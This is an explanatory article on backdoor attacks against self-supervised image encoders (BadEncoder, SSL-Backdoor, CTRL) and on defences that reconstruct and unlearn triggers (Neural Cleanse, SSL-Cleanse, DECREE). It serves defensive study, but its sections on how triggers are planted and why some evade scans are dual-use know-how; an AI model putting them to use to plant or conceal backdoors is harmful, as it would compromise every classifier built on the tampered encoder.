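# Removing backdoors from self-supervised encoders by reconstructing and unlearning the trigger

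## Self-supervised encoders and the backdoors planted in them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers, called the picture's representation. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing, so many users download a published one and build a small classifier on top of it for their own task, such as reading traffic signs. Anyone who tampers with the encoder or its training pictures can therefore affect many classifiers at once. Such tampering can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an image contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. All other images get their usual labels, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

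One family of defences searches for the trigger by optimisation and then trains the network further until the trigger has no effect. Researchers first developed these defences for classifiers trained on labelled images. Encoders are harder to defend this way because they come without labels, and whoever inspects one usually does not know what classifiers others will build on it.

### Three training recipes

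Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled images. The methods relevant here apply random alterations, called augmentations, to each image twice, cropping, recolouring and sometimes blurring it. The two resulting views form a positive pair, and training pushes the encoder to give them similar representations. The representations therefore come to depend mostly on content that survives the alterations, such as the shape of a dog.

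SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, does this with an encoder $f$ and a small extra network, the projection head $g$. A view $x$ becomes a representation $h = f(x)$ and then a projection $z = g(h)$, and the loss applies to $z$. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views. For a positive pair $(i, j)$ the loss is

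$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over the partner view and the $2(N-1)$ views of other images, called negatives, so the loss falls when a view is closer to its partner than to everything else in the batch. After training, the trainer discards $g$ and keeps $f$, so a backdoor must be in $f$ to reach later users.

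MoCo v2 uses the same kind of loss, InfoNCE, which Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, define for a query $q$ (one view), a positive key $k_+$ (the other view) and negative keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ (views of other images). With the scaled similarities $s_+ = q \cdot k_+/\tau$ and $s_n = q \cdot k_n/\tau$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_n e^{s_n}}$$

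SimCLR and MoCo v2 differ in where they get their negatives. SimCLR takes them from the current batch, so it works best with batches of several thousand images. MoCo v2 takes them from a queue of keys from earlier batches. These keys would soon be out of date if their encoder changed quickly, so MoCo v2 produces them with a second encoder that changes more slowly than the main one. The second encoder's weights $\theta_k$ are a moving average of the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$, updated as $\theta_k \leftarrow m\theta_k + (1-m)\theta_q$. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which introduced the original MoCo, sets $m$ to 0.999 by default.

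BYOL, short for "Bootstrap Your Own Latent", has no negatives, so an encoder could make all positive pairs identical by giving every picture the same vector. BYOL avoids this collapse in practice by making its two branches unequal. The main network has an extra predictor that predicts the second network's projection of the other view, and the loss is $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(p, z')$, where $p$ is the prediction and $z'$ is the projection. The second network receives no gradient; as in MoCo, its weights are a moving average of the main network's. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, stress that BYOL still pulls two views of one image together, as the contrastive methods do. Their attack depends on this, although its strength varies between training methods.

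### How a classifier inherits the backdoor

The usual way to use or test an encoder is to freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its representations of labelled images. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still treats this as the standard protocol. Some researchers instead train a small network with one or two hidden layers. Both are downstream classifiers. A downstream classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on images without a trigger, and its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's class.

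A downstream classifier receives only the vector $f(x)$. If the encoder gives a triggered picture of a ship almost the same vector as a picture of a truck, the classifier will give both the same label, however carefully its owner chose the training images. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) demonstrated this in *BadEncoder* with an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered the encoder, then trained a classifier on clean images from STL-10, another ten-class set. The classifier labelled 99.73% of triggered test images "truck", compared with 10.38% for a classifier that used the unaltered encoder. Accuracy on clean images was 76.18% with the altered encoder and 76.14% with the unaltered one.

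BadEncoder ties the trigger to a reference photograph of the target class, and in the same experiments the attack's success depended on which photograph was used. With one photograph of a truck the ASR was 99.73%, but with two others it was 11.64% and 0.23%, because the downstream classifier mislabelled those two photographs themselves. The backdoored encoder maps triggered inputs to a region of representation space, and the label for that region depends on how the downstream owner trains the classifier.

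### What the attacks leave behind

BadEncoder is a training-controlled attack, in which the attacker holds a clean encoder and changes its weights directly. GhostEncoder, a later attack whose triggers vary from image to image, is of the same type. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such an attack by computing the average cosine similarity between the representations of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.22 to only 0.29 on a clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one, which mapped triggered images of every class into one dense cluster.

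In a poisoning-only attack, the attacker only gets altered images into the training data, which trainers often scrape from the web without inspection. SSL-Backdoor, by Saha and colleagues, places a trigger, a small visible square patch, only on images of the target class. They hypothesize that a rigid patch makes two views of an image easy to match, so the encoder learns to detect the patch and associates it with the features of the target class. A control experiment is consistent with this hypothesis. When the patch appeared in only one of the two views, a MoCo v2 encoder produced an average of 52 false assignments to the target class, compared with 461 in the normal attack and 23 on a clean encoder. In a two-dimensional projection of the backdoored encoder's representations, triggered images clustered near the target class, while on the clean encoder they were scattered.

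*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, which uses a faint change to certain frequencies of the image as its trigger instead of a patch. The change is hard to see, and cropping does not remove it because it spreads over every pixel. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, CTRL reached an attack success rate of 85.3% on a SimCLR encoder.

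Their account of why this works starts from a simplification: the representation of a triggered image is a mixture of the image's and the trigger's, $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $x$ is a target-class image and $r$ the trigger. Training raises the similarity of two views, and multiplying out that similarity gives, among other terms,

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right)$$

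where the plus sign marks the second view. Raising this term draws the trigger and the target class together, with no label anywhere in the process. Li and colleagues call the result entanglement. The model also predicts that a trigger can be too strong, since at large $\alpha$ the trigger swamps the image content. To check, they looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered image and counted those from the target class. As they strengthened the trigger the share climbed from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0, and the ASR followed with some delay. In an ordinary supervised backdoor the ASR rises to about 100% and stays there.

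Poisoning leaves a subtler trace than direct control of training. The representations of triggered images mix with those of genuine target-class images instead of forming a separate tight cluster. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) also reports that adding the trigger to images of other classes does not consistently make their representations similar. Both kinds of attack remain common test cases. For example, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses BadEncoder and CTRL.

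### Neural Cleanse, the supervised ancestor

The idea of reconstructing a trigger and training against it comes from work on ordinary classifiers. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label every picture a stop sign requires changing many pixels, but if "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

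Their method tries each label $y_t$ in turn as the possible target. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that say what to paint and where:

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, F((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda |m|$$

$F$ is the whole classifier and $\ell$ its classification error, so the first part rewards a trigger that sends clean images to $y_t$. The second part penalises the size of the mask, which is the sum of its values. The search yields one candidate trigger per label, with sizes $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and each gets an anomaly index:

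$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|)}$$

A label counts as suspicious if its trigger is unusually small and its index exceeds 2. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers, which all scored above 3, and their clean counterparts, which all scored below 2.

For the repair, they took a sample of clean training images (10% of the set in most cases), put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and retrained the model for one pass. The ASR fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. In the four models backdoored by data poisoning, the same retraining on clean images alone left the ASR above 93%, so the repair of those models depended on the reconstructed trigger.

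Even with labels, Neural Cleanse can fail. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck and miss a patch, and that it can find a near-perfect trigger for a class with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one such "trigger" looked like an actual airplane. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, which used images of 32 by 32 pixels, triggers larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out from the candidates for clean labels. The method is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on pre-trained vision encoders.

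### Why it breaks down on encoders

An encoder has no list of labels to scan, so the obvious workaround is to train a linear probe on a labelled dataset and scan the resulting classifier. Zheng and colleagues tried this on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class. For SSL-Backdoor, the scan of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an anomaly index of 2.05, just over the threshold, but scans with STL-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, missed the backdoor. The scan didn't detect CTRL on any of the three datasets. Two other groups ran similar scans on encoders with BadEncoder-type backdoors, using SVHN, a set of house-number digits, as one of their tasks.

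| Backdoored encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor (Zheng and colleagues) | 2.05 | 1.42 | 1.68 | – |
| CTRL (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.16 | – |
| Target from SVHN only (Feng and colleagues) | – | 1.23 | 1.49 | 2.18 |
| BadEncoder, target from each task (Jia and colleagues) | – | 1.25 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

*Anomaly index from Neural Cleanse; values above 2 indicate a backdoor.*

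Zheng and colleagues conclude that the scan works only for a defender who knows the downstream task. Feng and colleagues largely agree and add that some image-text encoders classify without a trained classifier, which leaves nothing to scan. Judging by the scores, knowing the task may not be enough either. For SSL-Backdoor, STL-10 has a lower index than the traffic signs, even though STL-10 has an airplane class and the traffic signs do not. In the BadEncoder row, no index reached 2, although every task included the target class. Two nearly identical tests, both with the digit one from SVHN as target, scored 2.18 and 1.34. On a ten-class task, the median and the typical deviation are computed from only ten numbers, so a score of 2.05 is weak evidence either way.

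CTRL is also hard for the scan to detect because its trigger covers every pixel. Such a trigger needs a large mask, however faint it is, so mask size does not reveal it. Li and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed against CTRL in all their trials, with an average index of 0.72.

### Reading the success rates

Researchers do not all count the ASR in the same way, and the main disagreement is over test images that already belong to the target class. Let $\pi$ be their share of the test set, $r$ the share of them that the classifier still puts in the target class once they carry the trigger, and $a$ the success rate on all other images. Counting everything gives

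$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi r + (1-\pi)\,a$$

With ten equal classes, $r = 0.9$ and $a = 0.01$, this comes to 9.9%, although the trigger does almost nothing. Jia and colleagues count all test images, which explains why their clean STL-10 classifier has an "ASR" of 10.38%. On SVHN, where the target was the most common digit, the clean baseline was 46.11%. In the CTRL experiments, failed rival attacks scored between 10.5% and 11.2% on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, report values under 2% on CIFAR-10 after removal, with clean accuracy around 80%. Values that low are hardly possible if target-class images count as successes, so Zheng and colleagues evidently exclude those images.

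Leaving them out does not bring the baseline to zero, because clean classifiers also make mistakes. Saha and colleagues report the number of false positives, meaning images of other classes classified as the target class, and their clean MoCo v2 encoders averaged 23 on 5,000 patched validation images. The ASR after a defence is therefore best compared with a clean encoder's ASR, counted the same way, and clean accuracy with the defended encoder's accuracy before the defence.

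### What the defender has to work with

Zheng and colleagues assume that the defender has the encoder's weights and a small set of unlabelled images, which need not come from the encoder's training data. In their experiments, this set was 5 to 10% of the size of the training set. The defender needs the weights because the search for a trigger follows gradients back through the network to the pixels. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the tasks the encoder will later be used for, and does not have the poisoned dataset. Feng and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions, with little or no access to the pre-training data.

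Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse assumes that the defender has a set of correctly labelled images. It uses the labels to define what effect each candidate trigger should have, and to supply the correct answer for triggered images during retraining. A defence for encoders can't assume labels are available, so it needs a substitute for both purposes.

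## How a trigger is reconstructed without labels

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, uses labels to set the goal of each search, but an encoder has no labels, so the search needs a different goal. SSL-Cleanse sorts unlabelled images into clusters and treats each cluster as a possible target class. DECREE, by Feng and colleagues, searches without target classes for a small trigger that gives all images nearly the same representation.

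### The trigger as a mask and a pattern

Both methods describe a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The mask has one value per pixel, shared by all three colour channels. A value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, 0 leaves it alone, and values in between blend the two. The mask for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels sums to 25. A real patch needs only zeros and ones, but intermediate values let the search change the mask gradually. Feng and colleagues define 1 as a pixel that stays, but they then minimise the mask's sum, which yields a small trigger only if 1 means "replaced". Their formulas are therefore written below with 1 meaning "replaced".

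The encoder's weights stay fixed during the search. At each step, the defender's program stamps the current trigger onto a batch of clean images, passes them through the encoder and measures how far their representations are from the goal. It then backpropagates this error through the encoder to adjust the trigger's mask and pattern slightly.

A large enough trigger can always reach the goal. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a photograph of a truck, every image becomes that photograph, and any encoder will give all of them the same vector. The size of the trigger is therefore what distinguishes a backdoored network from a clean one. Wang and colleagues express this for classifiers with $|T_t|$, the size of the planted trigger for target class $t$, and $\delta_i$, the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class $i$:

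$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_i$$

The first inequality holds for any planted trigger that works on all images, because that trigger is one such change. The second is an assumption, which requires the attacker to keep the trigger small, as an attacker who wants to avoid notice has reason to do, and the clean classes to be hard to reach. SSL-Cleanse and DECREE both rely on a version of this assumption that replaces the class with a cluster or a region of representation space.

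### Choosing the number of clusters

SSL-Cleanse first runs the defender's unlabelled images through the suspect encoder and groups the resulting representation vectors with K-means. K-means starts with $K$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The groups can stand in for classes because encoders trained without labels still tend to place images of the same class close together, as Feng and colleagues also observe.

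K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and the defender does not know how many classes there are. Zheng and colleagues therefore try a range of values and rate each result by its silhouette score. For one image $i$ the score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from the image's representation to the others in its cluster, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the score is 0.6, so the image fits its cluster well. If $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, the score is −0.25, so the image would fit better in the other cluster. Averaging over all images gives one score for each $K$.

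The score may keep rising slowly as $K$ grows, so a common alternative to choosing the highest score is to look for the elbow, the point where a steep rise turns into a slow one. Kneedle, a general-purpose algorithm for finding elbows, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and computes how far the curve lies above the diagonal at each point. A peak in that difference counts as an elbow if the difference then drops far enough. SSL-Cleanse uses the first elbow.

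Silhouette curves are bumpy, and on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, plain Kneedle stopped at an early bump and returned 20 clusters. Zheng and colleagues' version, the sliding-window Kneedle, first replaces each score with an average over neighbouring values of $K$. Suppose the scores at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 clusters are 0.10, 0.24, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Plain Kneedle could treat the drop after 20 as an elbow. Averaging each score with its two neighbours gives 0.18, 0.23 and 0.25 for 20, 30 and 40 clusters, which removes the drop. On the real curve, the smoothed version placed the first elbow at 100, the true number of classes.

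The difference between 20 and 100 clusters matters for the next step. With 20 clusters, an average cluster contains five classes. A backdoor that draws images towards one of those classes makes them resemble only about a fifth of the cluster, so the search has a poorly defined goal. Too many clusters do less harm, up to a point. They split a class into several pieces, and the planted trigger can still reach each piece, but the defender has to run more searches. The exact match on ImageNet-100 is encouraging, but the defender still has to choose the width of the window, and an unfamiliar dataset has no known class count against which to check the number of clusters.

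### One search per cluster

Call the clusters $D_1, \dots, D_K$. For each one, SSL-Cleanse looks for a mask $m_i$ and a pattern $\Delta_i$ that move images from the other clusters towards it. Zheng and colleagues call this step representation-oriented trigger reverse. In outline, it minimises

$$-\,\underset{x \notin D_i,\; y \in D_i}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(y)\big) \;+\; \lambda\, R(m_i, \Delta_i)$$

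where $x'$ is the stamped version of $x$ and $y$ is an untouched member of the cluster. The first term falls as the stamped images become more similar to the cluster. The second penalises large triggers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Zheng and colleagues label the first term "MSE", for mean squared error, although the formula is a negative cosine similarity. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 the two goals coincide, because $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

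Even a perfect trigger rarely brings the first term down to −1, because the members of a cluster differ from one another. If their average pairwise similarity is $c$, no vector can have an average similarity to them above $\sqrt{c}$, which is 0.8 when $c = 0.64$. The search can therefore improve the first term less for loose clusters than for tight ones, so the same $\lambda$ has a relatively larger effect on them. Some of the variation in trigger size between clusters will come from this difference in tightness rather than from a backdoor.

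The penalty $R$ depends on the kind of trigger. For patch triggers, it is the size of the mask, as in Neural Cleanse. For whole-image triggers, such as the frequency change in the CTRL attack, it is the trigger's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The two measures can rank two triggers in opposite orders. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 5-by-5 patch changes 25 pixels and a whole-image trigger changes all 1,024. But if the patch shifts each colour value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, its L2 norm is $0.5\sqrt{75} \approx 4.3$, while a shift of 0.02 across the whole image has a norm of only $0.02\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.1$. A penalty on the norm therefore lets the search spread a faint change over the whole image, which a penalty on mask size discourages.

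The reconstructed trigger is larger than necessary if $\lambda$ is too small, and has little effect if $\lambda$ is too large. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of clean images still get the target label when the trigger is added. An encoder outputs no labels, so a defender must decide how similar its outputs need to be for the trigger to count as successful. Zheng and colleagues refer to a supplement for their $\lambda$ schedule, but the paper's ECCV 2024 page lists none. The abstract does link to the source code, which anyone repeating the method will need because the trigger sizes used in the final test depend on the schedule.

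Running one search per cluster also takes time. In Neural Cleanse, the search took 14.6 seconds per label on a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues found that about ten steps of each search were enough to identify the most suspicious labels. They finished the search only for the top 100 labels and, for comparison, another 100 chosen at random, which cut the total time to 1.3 hours. The same shortcut should work for an encoder with hundreds of clusters.

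### Finding the outlier

The searches produce one trigger per cluster, and SSL-Cleanse then checks whether any of them is abnormally small. It uses the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse. Suppose an encoder has ten clusters, and the masks have these sizes:

200, 190, 210, 205, 195, 215, 185, 198, 207, 60

The median is 199. The distances from the median are 1, 9, 11, 6, 4, 16, 14, 1, 8 and 139, and their median is 8.5. The last mask therefore has an anomaly index of

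$$\frac{139}{1.4826 \times 8.5} \approx 11$$

This is far above the usual threshold of 2. The next highest index is 1.3, for the mask of size 215. The factor 1.4826 converts the median distance into an estimate of the standard deviation, assuming the sizes are normally distributed.

Medians are useful here because one extreme value hardly affects them. With the ordinary mean (186.5) and standard deviation (43), the small mask would lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, because the mask itself inflates the standard deviation. The median version also works with several small masks. If the target class had split into three of the ten clusters, all three would still stand out, but if it had split into five, the median would fall between the two groups and none would. The method therefore assumes that most clusters don't belong to the target class, just as Wang and colleagues assume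 that most of a classifier's labels have no backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues call their version the size-norm outlier test, because it examines mask sizes for patch triggers and magnitudes for whole-image triggers. The defender does not know which kind the attacker used, so must check both.

With a threshold of 2, the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of clusters. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the sizes were independent and normal, a clean encoder with ten clusters would produce at least one false alarm 21% of the time, and one with 100 clusters would do so 90% of the time. Real sizes may not follow this pattern, and the evidence from classifiers is mixed. In their backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues flagged the correct label but also 23 clean ones, close to the 29 that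 a normal distribution predicts. The clean version of the same model stayed below the threshold. Estimating the false-alarm rate for encoders therefore requires experiments on clean encoders.

### DECREE and the dense region

DECREE starts from the dense cluster that triggered images form in a backdoored encoder. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 there, compared with 0.29 in a clean encoder. Clusters of ordinary images closely surround this dense cluster, so Feng and colleagues reason that a small change to the input should push any image into it. A clean encoder has no such cluster, so a trigger should have to cover much more of the image to make the representations equally similar.

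The defender therefore does not need to know where the region is. DECREE takes a batch of $N$ clean images, stamps the same candidate trigger on each and computes the average similarity over all pairs:

$$C(m,\Delta) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big)$$

It then looks for the smallest mask that makes this average high enough:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(m,\Delta) > 0.99$$

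The notation $\|m\|_1$ stands for the sum of the mask's values. If each representation is scaled to length 1, $C$ equals the squared length of their average. This average is short when the vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, and it has length 1 when they all point the same way. The search can therefore increase $C$ by aligning the representations in any direction, so the formula needs no target. The penalty on the mask favours the direction that needs the smallest mask, which in a backdoored encoder should be the direction of the attacker's target.

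DECREE flags an encoder if the relative size of the trigger is below 0.1. The relative size is the mask's sum divided by the largest sum an input image can have, which is $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. For example, a mask with a sum of 113.99 has a relative size of 0.037.

Feng and colleagues defend the threshold partly on grounds of stealth, arguing that a trigger covering more than 20% of an image would be too conspicuous to be realistic. They also planted white patches of different sizes in encoders for 32-by-32 images and reconstructed each one:

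| Planted patch | Relative size of the reconstruction | Sum of its mask (rounded) | Share of the image the planted patch covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.012 | 36 | 2% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.014 | 44 | 5% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.037 | 114 | 10% |
| 12 × 12 | 0.044 | 135 | 14% |
| 14 × 14 | 0.049 | 151 | 19% |

*Results from Feng and colleagues; a relative size below 0.1 indicates a backdoor.*

The largest patch has almost eight times the area of the smallest, but its reconstruction is only about four times as large. Feng and colleagues suggest that the values are small because the encoder learns only part of the trigger. Colour made more difference than size. A 10-by-10 patch in green or purple gave a relative size of about 0.08, which is twice the value for the white one and not far below the threshold.

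The threshold of 0.1 could mean either 10% or 30% of the image, because the mask has one value per pixel but the divisor counts three colour values per pixel. If the mask's sum counts each pixel once, the relative size can never exceed one third, and the threshold corresponds to 307 fully replaced pixels, or 30% of the image. If the sum counts each pixel three times, the threshold is 10%. The comparison between encoders works under both readings because the same rule applies to all of them, but the argument from stealth depends on which reading is right.

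DECREE is fast because it needs only one search per encoder. In a timing test it took 16 to 20 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train the downstream classifier it scans. DECREE also needs few images. The relative size was 0.034 with 50 unlabelled images and 0.037 with 1,000. The images don't have to come from the pre-training data. Feng and colleagues argue that the backdoor links the trigger to a place in representation space, so adding the trigger to almost any image can move its representation there. They apply the same procedure to image-text encoders.

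### A cluster or a dense region

The two methods rest on different assumptions about where triggered images end up. SSL-Cleanse assumes that they land near a cluster of the defender's images. This suits poisoning-only attacks, in which the attacker ties the trigger to a class in the training data and the defender has similar images. The assumption is less certain to hold for BadEncoder, where the target can be any photograph. If the target is a house number and the defender's images show animals and vehicles, no cluster represents the target. The search may still find an unusually small trigger for a nearby cluster, but such a cluster may not exist.

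DECREE does not have this problem, since it can find a dense region anywhere, but the region must be very dense. When a trigger only mixes images into the target class, as CTRL's does, the triggered images may be no more alike than ordinary members of that class. If ordinary members have an average similarity of 0.64, for example, the attacker's own trigger fails the 0.99 requirement, and the search has to enlarge the mask until something else meets it. Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Their encoders with SSL-Backdoor and CTRL both had relative sizes of about 0.23, so DECREE missed them. They give other reasons, namely that SSL-Backdoor had an attack success rate below 10% in their tests and that CTRL's trigger covers the whole image. Their measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

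DECREE's single threshold also has to work for every encoder, across architectures and training data. The outlier test in SSL-Cleanse compares clusters within one encoder, so it can tolerate an encoder in which all triggers are small or all are large, but it needs enough clusters, most of them unaffected, and a reasonable estimate of how many there are. SSL-Cleanse also identifies the target cluster, whereas DECREE shows only that a small trigger can move embeddings toward some common direction. If the attacker planted two backdoors, one DECREE search finds at most the one with the smaller trigger.

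Both methods assume that the trigger is fixed, meaning that the same mask and pattern work on every image. A trigger that changes from image to image, as in GhostEncoder, has no single $m$ and $\Delta$ to find. Both also assume that the trigger is universal, affecting images of every class except the target. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could restrict a trigger to certain classes to avoid detection. A search that averages over all images would then return a change larger than the real trigger, because that change would have to work on the remaining classes too.

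The third assumption is that the trigger is small, in area for DECREE and in either area or magnitude for SSL-Cleanse. To support the narrower version, Feng and colleagues took the triggers from WaNet and Invisible, two attacks on ordinary classifiers that alter the whole image, and planted them in encoders using BadEncoder's method. The attack success rates were 10.23% and 10.02% on a ten-class task, about what a clean encoder would give. They concluded that such triggers can hardly succeed against self-supervised encoders. This conclusion is too strong, because CTRL succeeds with a whole-image trigger designed to survive the augmentations of self-supervised training.

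### How closely the result matches the planted trigger

The search returns the smallest effective trigger it can find, which is usually not the attacker's. Wang and colleagues compared reconstructed triggers with the originals in classifiers. In four models with a planted white square, the reconstruction appeared in the same place as the original but was smaller. The mask values summed to 14.71 instead of 16 for traffic signs, and to 171 instead of 576 for a face-recognition model with larger images. Some pixels were also the wrong colour. They explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

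In two other face-recognition models, whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the reconstructed triggers matched the originals much less closely. One of these models had a square trigger with a mask sum of 3,481. Its reconstruction had a sum of 311, looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. The reconstructed triggers in all six models still sent more than 97.5% of images to the target label.

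Wang and colleagues tested whether the original and reconstructed triggers use the same mechanism by comparing how they activate the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer most relevant to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of these neurons was 43 on clean images, 304 with the original trigger and 270 with the reconstructed one. In the model with the large square trigger, the figures were 2.1, 17.1 and 8.1, so the reconstructed trigger activated the same neurons only about half as strongly as the original.

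For encoders, the evidence that reconstructed triggers resemble the planted ones is mainly visual. Feng and colleagues planted their patches in the lower right corner. The triggers that DECREE reconstructed from backdoored encoders clustered towards that corner, while those from clean encoders spread over the whole image. Feng and colleagues note that detection does not require an exact copy, because the decision depends only on the trigger's size. Removal requires a closer match, because training the encoder to ignore a trigger that activates only part of the backdoor may leave the rest in place.

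## How the encoder is trained to ignore the reconstructed trigger

After reconstructing the triggers, SSL-Cleanse trains the encoder further so that stamping one on an image no longer changes the image's representation. The training target is the suspect encoder's own output on the clean image, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the image's correct label. Zheng and colleagues call this procedure Self-supervised Clustering Unlearning.

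### The procedure

The defender starts with the suspect encoder $f$, a set of unlabelled images sorted into clusters $D_1, \dots, D_K$, and the triggers reconstructed for those clusters.

1. Copy $f$ to get a second encoder $f'$ with the same weights. Freeze $f$, which becomes the reference. From here on, only $f'$ changes.
2. Take a clean image $x$ from a cluster $D_i$ and make two augmented views of it, $x_1$ and $x_2$.
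3. With probability one half, stamp $x_2$ with a trigger reconstructed for a different cluster $D_j$. Otherwise leave it alone. Call the result $\tilde{x}_2$.
4. Pass $x_1$ through the reference and $\tilde{x}_2$ through the copy.
5. Adjust the copy's weights to make the two outputs more similar, and go on to the next image.

The loss in the last step is the negative cosine similarity

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(f(x_1),\, f'(\tilde{x}_2)\big)$$

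It applies to the representation itself, so the defender does not need the projection head. After training, the defender keeps $f'$ and throws $f$ away.

To see what one update does, suppose a representation has only two numbers, the first large for ships and the second large for trucks, and the attacker's target is "truck". The defender samples a clean picture of a ship. The reference maps the first view to $(0.96, 0.28)$. The copy still has the backdoor, so it maps the stamped second view to $(0, 1)$, which a classifier labels as a truck. The similarity between the two representations is 0.28, so the loss is −0.28.

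For a target $u$ and an output $v$, both of length 1, the change in $v$ that lowers the loss fastest is $u - (u\cdot v)\,v$. Here that is

$$(0.96,\, 0.28) - 0.28\,(0,\, 1) = (0.96,\, 0)$$

Moving the output half that distance gives $(0.48, 1)$ and raises its similarity to the reference from 0.28 to 0.67. Real training changes the copy's weights, so the output moves less directly, and the outputs for other images move too.

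Suppose the defender had left the second view unstamped and the copy had returned $(0.936, 0.352)$. The similarity would already be 0.997 and the correction would be only 0.08 long, so this update would hardly change the encoder.

### Why a backdoored encoder can serve as the reference

The reference has the same backdoor as the copy, but it never receives a stamped view. A backdoored encoder behaves almost like a clean one on clean images, as the accuracy figures for BadEncoder show. The reference therefore gives the clean ship image a normal ship representation, and the copy learns to give the stamped ship image the same representation.

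This reasoning assumes that the defender's own images are free of the attacker's trigger. If a few of the ships carried it, the reference would represent them as trucks and the copy would learn to do the same. A defender who collects images from websites that the attacker poisoned runs some risk of this. SSL-Backdoor puts its patch only on images of the target class, so the reference's output for those images would still be roughly right. But the copy would still be trained on images that pair the patch with the target class, which is how the backdoor arose.

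### Which trigger goes on which image

The trigger stamped on an image has to come from a different cluster than the image's own. A trigger reconstructed for the truck cluster moves an image's embedding towards that cluster, so it changes little when stamped on a truck. The copy's output already agrees with the reference, and the update contains almost no information about the trigger. Stamping the same trigger on a ship produces a large disagreement for training to correct.

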